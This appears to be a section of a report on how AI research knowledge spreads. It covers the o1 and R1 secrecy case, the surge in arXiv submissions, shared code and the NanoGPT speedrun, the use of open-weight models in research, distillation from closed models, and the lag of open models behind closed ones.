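The harm from secrecy depends on how soon other laboratories learn or rediscover what the first one knows. In the best-known case, OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks after o1's announcement. It published R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the announcement, and reported scores close to o1's on several tests.

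Four months may be too short an estimate. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had made a discovery, known inside the company as Q*, that let a model solve certain mathematical problems. If this was an early version of the work behind o1, as later reports suggested, OpenAI kept its lead for at least 14 months. It also continued to improve the method while its rivals tried to match the first version.

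DeepSeek published the group-scoring rule used in R1 in a mathematics paper in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit organisation, published its own version of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in November 2024. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach in the same week as R1. Because several groups were already working on similar methods, OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its secret for long, whatever precautions it took.

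The release of o1 gave OpenAI's rivals proof that the approach would work. OpenAI's announcement included graphs showing that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. A research manager unsure whether to spend a lot of compute on the idea now had a good reason to do so. A company can hardly sell a product without revealing that the method behind it exists, even if it keeps the details secret.

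Customers can also learn from a model's answers, and even train their own models on them. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. DeepSeek's researchers later said they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train their base model probably contained some AI-written text. If OpenAI was right, R1 is weaker evidence of independent rediscovery, but still evidence that the secret was hard to keep.

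Employees take knowledge with them when they move. Suppose 100 people know about a method, and each has a 10% chance of moving to a competitor in a given year. If they decide independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one will leave within the first month. If only five people know, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is still 41%. Trade-secret law forbids people who leave from passing on confidential details, but it can't stop them from knowing which experiments are worth trying. Cottier and colleagues give Anthropic as an example of how fast a new company can catch up. It started in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, and two years later the researchers estimated that the training run for its Claude 2 model was the third-largest to date.

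Details that companies withhold can also leak. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's main design details, which OpenAI has never confirmed. They included a mixture of experts, a design that Google researchers had described in 2017. If the report was right, much of what OpenAI kept secret was which published techniques it had combined and at what scale.

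These cases are a biased sample, because we only hear about the secrets that got out. A method that obviously changes how a product behaves, as the one behind o1 did, is also easier to guess than a better way of filtering training text. Some advantages may therefore last much longer than the famous examples suggest.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* offers some evidence of such hidden advantages. Between 2022 and 2025, lasting differences between companies accounted for 14–18% of the variation in models' test scores. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Microsoft's figure probably reflects its small Phi models, which were trained partly on text generated by larger models. Microsoft had published that general idea in 2023 but not the full dataset, so a rival could know the idea and still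 be unable to copy it cheaply. The study averages each company's advantage over the whole period, so it can't show how quickly any advantage faded.

Efficiency also varied widely within companies. The study found that, among models from the same developer and after adjusting for release date, those near the top used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of these models had different purposes, and a general test would make a specialized model look inefficient. But if a company can't get the same efficiency from all its own models, a stolen recipe might not be enough for a competitor either.

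Estimates of the delay are hard to find, even in 2026. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the leaders, assumes that better methods benefit everyone. It acknowledges that companies may keep innovations from spreading, which could make catching up much slower, but argues that its long-run result holds as long as some progress is shared.

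If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a laboratory that is four months behind on every method needs about 1.4 times as much compute to get the same results, and one that is 14 months behind needs 2.9 times as much. These figures are upper limits if most methods are still public, as the techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were. They also assume that a secret eventually reaches everyone, which may not happen. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* cites a rule of American law under which a company that works out a competitor's secret through long and expensive reverse engineering can claim it as its own trade secret, so two companies may know a method that universities still don't.

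### Forty thousand papers a month

While the leading laboratories publish less about their best models, the total number of papers has risen sharply. Across all subjects, arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. In arXiv's AI category, they grew more than sixfold in two years, according to the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026).

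Boboris, who writes for arXiv, says AI tools are helping to drive the increase. September's papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. ArXiv had already stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review. The Decoder links that change to a flood of AI-generated review articles. In July 2026, arXiv warned that authors who left unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to papers that don't exist, would risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

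On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the cap, but a per-person limit can't do much about growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

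Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteer moderators have. Someone using AI tools may now get from a question to a result in days, she argues, and rejected papers also count toward the limit. The cap would matter most to very productive researchers, who might have to choose which results to share. Readers may benefit if these researchers combine small results into one good paper.

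More papers don't necessarily give researchers more ideas they can use. Someone who looks through 50 abstracts a day could have covered about 15% of arXiv's submissions in September 2016 but less than 4% in September 2026. If the number of good papers had stayed the same and the reader chose at random, they would find about a quarter as many good ones. In practice, researchers rely on colleagues, search tools and well-known names, which makes the loss smaller but puts unknown authors at a disadvantage. AI systems that read papers could also help, provided they can tell sound results from ones that only seem plausible.

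Even before the flood of papers, very few had much influence on the largest models. Cottier and colleagues found 66,175 AI publications by leading companies between 2010 and mid-2023, but their list of techniques used in large language models had only 26 entries. The other papers weren't all useless, since many were about different branches of AI or contributed small steps toward those techniques. But doubling the number of publications wouldn't have doubled the number of entries unless the extra papers were as good as the earlier ones.

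Paper counts have become a worse measure of research effort. If AI tools double the number of papers without adding any new results, an analyst who measures effort by counting papers will conclude that effort has doubled and that the returns to research have fallen. Estimates based on papers written before these tools spread, such as Ho and Whitfill's, are less distorted than any new estimate that includes papers from 2025 and 2026 would be.

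## Shared code, software frameworks and common benchmarks

Papers on new training methods often leave out details that a working program needs. In 2017 OpenAI published PPO, a reinforcement learning method meant to improve on an older one called TRPO. Companies later used PPO to train chatbots. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO and found that most of PPO's advantage came from nine smaller techniques in its standard code, such as rescaling rewards, which the PPO paper had treated as minor details or not mentioned. A reader who correctly implemented only the paper's main idea could therefore have missed most of the benefit.

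Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without looking at their authors' code, and reported in 2019 that he had succeeded with 63.5% of them. When he emailed authors for help, he succeeded with 85% of the papers whose authors replied and 4% of those whose authors didn't. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, but the gap suggests that many papers leave out something essential.

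*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) poses a similar challenge to AI agents. In each of 19 tasks, an agent gets a training program and must write a faster one, sometimes with hints that range from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Agents at the time struggled even with detailed hints. The result shows that even a good description can be hard to turn into working code, though newer agents are much better programmers.

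Working code also gives researchers a baseline, since they can change one line and measure the effect. Suppose a method takes 40 hours to reimplement and 500 people would like to try it. Releasing the code saves up to 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Most of the 500 would probably never have spent the 40 hours, though, so the release mainly leads more people to try the method.

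### From CUDA to FlashAttention

Most AI programs depend on several layers of shared software. The lowest is usually CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips (GPUs), which comes with fast routines for common calculations. Nvidia lets anyone use these routines for free but keeps much of the source code private. In 2014 it introduced cuDNN, a set of routines for neural networks, and reported that adding it to a then-popular program improved performance on a standard model by 36%.

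Frameworks such as PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, call these routines for the researcher. The researcher describes a network in a few lines of code, and the framework calculates how each weight should change during training. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard framework in January 2020. It said the switch had cut the time to try an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days. This is a leading laboratory's impression rather than a controlled measurement.

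A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. The best-known example in language modelling is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022. Attention compares every token in a text with every other, so a text of 8,192 tokens produces a grid of about 67 million scores. Ordinary code wrote this grid to the GPU's main memory and then read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the grid in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip, and keeps running totals so that it never stores the whole grid. The result is the same, but GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a widely used older program. Anyone whose framework includes the kernel gets the speedup without needing to understand how it works.

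Researchers also share complete training programs, mostly on GitHub, a website where anyone can copy a project and propose changes to it. Shared tests make these programs easier to compare. If two groups train on the same text and aim for the same loss, a difference in training time most likely comes from their methods or hardware.

### What shared code is worth

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that rewriting the world's widely used open-source software from scratch would cost $4.15 billion. They put the cost at $8.8 trillion if every company had to rewrite the open-source software it uses. The larger figure is closer to an upper limit, because it assumes that no company would sell or share its version. It also covers all kinds of software, of which AI is only a small part.

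Langenkamp and Yue (2022), in *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, used GitHub data to estimate what open source machine learning software had cost to write, and concluded that each dollar invested corresponded to at least $100 of economic value. They also interviewed researchers and developers, and found that open code creates this value by giving people standard tools, making experiments easier and bringing together communities of users. The interviews help explain why shared code matters, but they can't be used to estimate how much slower AI research would be without it.

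Shared code may partly make up for a shortage of skilled people. Brookings' *Five ways that open source software shapes AI policy* argues that well-written code lets an average data scientist use modern methods. *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022) studied how Google's release of its TensorFlow framework affected the supply of deep learning talent. It used more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn to measure how the newly available talent affected companies' market value. But a company's market value can rise because it expects to hire more easily or sell better products, even if research moves no faster.

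Citations are a more direct measure of use by other researchers, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2024 study of about 122,000 papers, mainly in biology and medicine, Giovanni Colavizza and colleagues found that papers that had appeared as preprints received about 20% more citations, and those with data in a public repository about 4% more. They found no significant effect from sharing code. Code may matter more in machine learning, where readers can often run it immediately.

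Even a large difference in citations wouldn't prove that releasing code caused it, because stronger teams may release code more often, and their papers would attract more citations anyway. A rule that makes ordinary teams release code could help separate the two effects. NeurIPS began asking authors for code in 2019, and the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to three-quarters in a year. But the conference asked everyone at once, so there is no similar group of papers to compare these with.

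### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an unusually well-documented case of many people improving one program. Contestants race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) took this target from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Record holders normally share their code, and the next contestant starts from it.

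| Date | Time | Main change | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Starting program | Karpathy's public code |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better representation of word order | Published technique |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer | New, with help from a draft paper |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Several changes to the architecture | Published techniques |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.0 min | FlexAttention | New PyTorch feature |
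| January 2025 | 2.9 min | Less precise arithmetic, smaller batches | Mixed |
| March 2026 | 86 s | 57 further records | Mixed, with more new ideas |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Larger tables of word sequences, new optimizer and kernels | Mixed |
| October 2026 | 6.7 s | Hints from a lookup table | New |

Muon, the contest's most influential invention, also depended on earlier shared work. It evens out the size of the weight adjustments in different directions, using a fast method of calculation from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse that Bernstein had sent to Jordan. Jordan had worked out many of Muon's settings in a similar contest for image recognition.

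Some records required little more than installing somebody else's software. In October 2024, a new version of PyTorch cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. A month later, a contestant cut the time from 7.2 to 5.0 minutes by rewriting the attention step to use FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that turns a short description of an attention pattern into a fast kernel.

The code also records ideas that nobody has written up as a paper. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* says that many of the improvements it describes had not appeared anywhere else. It estimates that changes to the model and its training saved roughly 19 seconds, and that engineering saved roughly 9, including 3 from FlashAttention-3.

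The latest record saved more in percentage terms than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) used the computers' ordinary processors, which were mostly idle during training, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages from famous books and other repeated text, the hints reduced the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. At a loss of 4, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 2%, and at a loss of 0.1, about 90%.

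The code shows that Brunborg's method is one of a series of related ideas. In early 2026 a contestant gave the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, and a later record used an 84.6-million-row table of longer sequences.

### Borrowed ideas and new ones

In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, in which 36 contributors had made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the gain and inventions for 14%. METR used an AI model to help with the classification, and adapting an idea is hard to distinguish from inventing one. Including Brunborg's later record would greatly increase the share of inventions.

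New ideas also took more work. In a second study that July, METR (2026) estimated that contestants had spent about 1,650 hours on the records up to April 2026. They spent about two hours on an imported idea for each 1% improvement in speed, and roughly eight times as long on an invented one. The two hours exclude the original inventor's work, so the comparison shows how much time sharing saves the borrower. The time saved across the whole field depends on how many people borrow the idea.

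The hours are uncertain. METR used an AI model to estimate them from the code, then corrected the estimates using interviews with two contestants about six records. For one record, the model estimated about seven hours, but the contestant remembered spending 40. METR did not include the roughly 500 hours that one of the two estimated he had spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

The same contestant's first record took him about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the program and the submission process. Without the code, he would have had to redo much of his predecessors' work. Both contestants said they had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that ideas had been the bottleneck. That makes the speedrun very different from frontier research, where experiments take most of the budget.

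METR found that from January 2025 onwards, a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The work required stayed roughly constant while training time halved, so the difficulty parameter β in Jones's model was close to zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range. New software and papers from outside may also have given the contestants new ideas as they used up the old ones.

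Open code didn't guarantee steady progress, though. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes little improvement between January and August 2025, although anyone could download the program. Ten of the 38 contributors up to April 2026 account for 90% of the total gain. The speedrun therefore seems to have needed both open code and a few people willing to work on it for weeks. The speedrun can't show how much the openness contributed, because nobody has run the same contest with hidden code.

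### From small models to large ones

Some evidence suggests that the methods also work outside the contest. Jordan tried the program from 18 October 2024 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as large as the contest's model. Matching GPT-2 on a test of common sense cost $233 with this program and $576 with Karpathy's, about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the same version was about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting program. Some of the advantage may have disappeared at the larger size, though the two comparisons use different tests.

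Karpathy has since used many of the contest's improvements in nanochat, another public training program. By January 2026 he could train a model that beat the largest GPT-2 model for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cheaper chips and better data also helped lower the cost.

Moonshot AI used the Muon optimizer to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, but first had to modify it because training became unstable at that size. Estimates of how much compute Muon saves differ. Moonshot's researchers reported in 2025 that it needed about half as much as AdamW, the usual optimizer. Later that year, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned both optimizers carefully and found that Muon's advantage shrank from 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. They argued that earlier studies had often compared new optimizers with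 a badly tuned AdamW.

Other improvements are even less likely to transfer, because contestants can tune every setting for one model, one dataset and one target. When METR had AI agents work on the March 2026 program, the best agent improved it by about 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Brunborg's hints may also help large models less, because a model trained on trillions of tokens can memorize more of the repeated text without them.

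The contest can also miss good ideas, since a method that helps only in large models would never set a record.

### Private programs and shared habits

The leading laboratories use public frameworks but mostly keep their own training programs private. DeepSeek is a partial exception. In February 2025 it released several kernels and tools for making chips work together, but not its full training framework. Google reported in May 2025 that an AI system had made a kernel used for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. A typical speedrun record cuts training time by about as much, but its code is public, so laboratories can learn from the contest while revealing little to the contestants.

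Companies have good reasons to release their frameworks but not the code for their best models. In Digital Tonto's *Here's why Google is open sourcing some of its most important technology*, Rajat Monga, who led the TensorFlow team, said the code had become faster and more flexible since its release. Google got free improvements, and more people learned to use its tools. Releasing the code for its best model would help competitors more directly. Most outsiders would gain less from that code than from a framework, because a group with eight GPUs doesn't need code for coordinating tens of thousands.

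Shared tools can also steer research towards whatever they already do well. In 2020, Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery", arguing that an idea may succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. A year earlier, Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google had described how this affected capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition. Software frameworks had fast kernels for standard operations but not for the ones capsules needed, so experiments were slow and researchers had less reason to continue. Better tools can reduce the problem, as FlexAttention does by letting researchers try many kinds of attention without writing a kernel for each, but it doesn't help with designs that don't use attention.

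The speedrun creates a similar habit. Its program contains almost a hundred records' worth of tuning, nearly all of it for a Transformer. Jordan lists a version with a different architecture, RWKV, as a separate project. Even if another architecture would be 20% faster after equal tuning, someone who tried it in the main contest would have to give up many of the accumulated improvements and would probably not beat the current record. Most contestants therefore have little reason to switch.

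## Open weights as material for research

A shared training program mainly helps people who can afford to train a model, while open weights also help those who can't.

A paid interface usually lets a researcher send a text and read the answer. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, but they choose the method and reveal little about it. Researchers who have the weights can do much more:

- They can inspect the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, and alter some of those numbers to see how the answer changes.
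- They can continue training the model on any text, with any method.
- They can compress it, for instance by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary gaming graphics card.
- They can keep a copy and repeat an experiment years later on the same model.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers that used open models in ways that required the weights. About 67% fine-tuned a model, 27% studied its internals and 27% compressed it. In a comparison sample of papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing with the models except prompt them. Because the first sample includes only papers that needed the weights, these figures show what researchers use weights for, but not how much AI research depends on them.

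One example of research that used open weights is prefix-tuning, which Stanford researchers developed on GPT-2 in 2021. It leaves most of the model unchanged and trains a small add-on for each new task. The paper has more than 4,000 citations. Another group used a model's weights to work out how to alter an image so that the model would produce an output the attacker chose, and succeeded over 80% of the time.

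Providers can also withdraw closed models. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked 74,029 papers on language processing and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. About 72% of these used at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34% used one that had already been shut down. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

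Keeping a model's weights doesn't guarantee identical results, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change the model's answers. A finding may still be true even if nobody can rerun the experiment behind it, and testing it on a different model can be more informative than repeating the original experiment.

### Weights without the training data

None of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied came with its original training data. Without that data, it is hard to know whether a model has solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training.

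In 2025, researchers trained a Qwen mathematics model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning with rewards given at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Another group then gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each test question, and it completed more than half of them exactly, so the test was probably in its training data.

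Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, notes that many academic experiments use Qwen and that the results may not carry over to other models. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen could therefore have mistaken a peculiarity of that model for an advance.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training text, training code and copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can search the text for test questions, which takes little compute, or remove some documents and retrain the model, which takes a lot. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for deciding which models suit a given research question. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that weights are immediately useful to developers, but that people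 also need data and code to study and modify a system properly.

Models with available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. These figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2.2 billion downloads.

### From Llama to Qwen

Open-weight models are now standard in language research. Dong and colleagues found that 54% of papers published since 2023 used at least one open-weight model and 48% used a closed model from one of the three big providers, with many using both.

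In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) looked at 157,446 papers from all the sciences. In the first half of 2026, 87% of papers that used several model families included an open one, compared with 44% of papers that used only one family. The lower figure is probably better evidence of what researchers prefer, since researchers comparing models tend to include as many as they can. Researchers at Chinese institutions accounted for 44% of the increase in open-weight use since 2023, and they mostly chose Chinese models. Dunivin therefore warns against treating the increase as a general turn toward open science.

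Until 2024 the usual choice was Llama. By 2026 Qwen had overtaken it on every measure, according to Dunivin and to Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*:

| Measure | Source | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 476 million | 942 million |
| Share of new adapted models, February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 11% | 69% |
| Share of papers using one family, 2026 | Dunivin | 8.6% | 22.0% |
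| Share of papers using several families, 2026 | Dunivin | 41.3% | 62.1% |

DeepSeek appeared in 26% of the papers that used several model families but only 3% of those that used one. Its main models are very large, while Alibaba releases Qwen in many small sizes that are easier to run.

Download counts are a rough measure of use, because automatic software tests can fetch the same small model repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day. They still found that Chinese developers had overtaken American ones, with 17.1% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, against 15.8%. Both shares are small because more than half of the downloads were of models from unaffiliated users and online communities, who often adapt other people's models.

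Most researchers also use small models. In Dong and colleagues' data, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of open-weight mentions where the size was known. Many universities cannot run the largest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at 4 bits per parameter, holding the weights alone would take 18 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

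### Would the research have happened anyway?

These figures can't show how much research would have been lost without open weights. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that leading laboratories should have to release small versions of their models, calls the 2023 release of LLaMA a natural experiment. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from LLaMA. But the count has no comparison group, and some of those researchers could have used an older open model instead.

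An economic analysis that combined publication records with GitHub data comes closer to a causal estimate. It found that research activity among people working on language models increased significantly after LLaMA's release. This result is hard to interpret because LLaMA came out less than three months after ChatGPT and a few weeks before GPT-4, when interest in language models was rising everywhere.

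### Methods that closed laboratories adopted

The benefit to AI progress is larger if the leading laboratories also use what outsiders learn from open models. They rarely disclose their methods, but OpenAI has confirmed several cases:

- Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without needing a separate reward model. Stanford researchers tested it in 2023 on GPT-2 and two other open models. OpenAI began offering it to customers for fine-tuning in December 2024.
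- YaRN helps a model handle longer texts than it was trained on. Independent researchers developed it on Llama models in 2023, and OpenAI used it in its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025.
- Attention sinks are tokens at the start of a text that models attend to heavily even when they carry little meaning. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere studied them in Llama 2 and other open models. OpenAI cited this work for a feature of gpt-oss that lets the model attend to nothing.

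We know about the last two only because OpenAI described gpt-oss when it released the weights. Its closed models may use more such methods, or may not use these two.

Developers of open models benefit too. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interviewee from the Allen Institute says others built on the institute's models to improve data generation, which was "a big unblocker for the team."

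These are all useful refinements, but according to Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), the largest advances have mostly come from companies with a lot of computing power. He gives modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models as examples.

### Training on a closed model's answers

Developers also train open models on the output of closed ones. In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting chatbot, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make.

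People usually call this distillation, though Ho considers the term inaccurate here. In the original technique, the smaller model learns from the probabilities the larger one assigns to every possible next token. Users of closed models can generally see only the text produced, which contains much less information.

Even so, a model can learn a lot from another model's answers alone. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on text written by R1. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. After this training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Ho says about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, and he cites an estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

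Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that Google has similar complaints about Gemini, which one actor allegedly prompted more than 100,000 times to learn how it works.

Ho guesses that distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, can make a developer's computing power several times more effective, but probably can't make up for having only a tenth as much. He also notes that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so developers can't rely on distillation alone.

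### A gap of several months

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both estimates use an index that combines scores from many tests.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This rule is generous because an open model can count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. If open models had to score higher, the average gap would be six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 the previous November. By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

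The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Closed laboratories also have not released some of their strongest models.

More recent estimates cover particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about 7 months on a spatial reasoning test in September. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

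A gap of several months matters little for many kinds of research. A study of how models store facts, for example, doesn't need the latest model. But researchers who can run only small models are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match frontier models.

### Copying, shared papers or skill

Even a six-month gap is surprisingly short, given how little computing power some open developers have. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Ho.

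We would expect the poorer results on private tests whether open developers had copied closed models' answers on familiar kinds of problems or had copied nothing and trained their models to do well on public tests.

The short gap could also come from shared knowledge. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had described in detail. A public result can also help when its details are missing, as the release of o1 did. Ho gives another example, AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

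Independent skill must explain part of it. DeepSeek invented a form of attention that greatly reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend far more on other research computing than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy everything they needed. If a training run takes three months, as Ho supposes, a developer four months behind has only one month to learn from a new closed model before starting its own run. Such a developer was probably already working on similar methods, unless it copied only in the later, shorter stages of training.

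The explanation for the gap affects what it implies for AI progress. Developers who only copy the leading models can catch up without helping anyone go further, and they would fall behind if closed laboratories stopped them from collecting those models' answers. Those who invent and publish their own methods help the whole field, including closed competitors.

### Who pays for open models?

Supporters of open weights argue that releases let many more people do research. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* says these releases have lowered barriers to entry and sped up innovation. In Interconnects AI's *Towards American Truly Open Models*, Nathan Lambert calls for more American investment in open models for this reason.

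The worry is that open models will give developers less reason to pay for expensive training. Suppose a model earns its developer $200 million a month until an equally good open model appears, and nothing afterwards. If the open model appears after a year, the developer can recover $2.4 billion in training and research costs, but if it appears after four months, the developer can recover only $800 million. Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that closed companies' protection from competition is shrinking.

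Lambert's own account suggests that the loss is smaller than this. He writes in Interconnects AI that many people, including him, still pay for the most intelligent model, and that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A company that can earn money only while it is ahead may also invest more to stay ahead. But that depends on open models remaining clearly worse, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

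Use of both open and closed models rose sharply after DeepSeek released R1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). This suggests that one strong open model didn't destroy the market for closed ones. But closed companies might have sold even more without R1, since demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

The same paper compares recent American open-weight releases to the software industry's response to open source in the 1990s. A company can give away one layer of its technology and earn money from infrastructure, tools and customer relationships. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so both can more easily afford to give models away than a company that mostly sells access to its models.

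Such companies can also change their minds. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that outside developers would help improve Meta's open models, but in April 2026 the company released its new model Muse Spark only through its own services. Baidu became more open after R1, while Ho sees signs that Alibaba is becoming more closed. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, researchers could keep using the Qwen models they already have but would need to get newer models from another developer.

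## What automated AI researchers can do so far

Automated AI researchers are AI agents that do AI research tasks in place of people. A laboratory can now use them to increase its research effort without hiring anyone, but how much they add depends on which tasks they can do. A research project usually involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and judging the result. Agents are now very good at writing and running code, particularly when a program can score the result. They are much less reliable at choosing between ideas and working out what a result means.

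### Coding and optimization

The best-known measure of these abilities is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success on this curve is 50%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On coding and optimization, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

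A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. If the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, the model would succeed 80% of the time (odds of four to one) on tasks of just under seven hours.

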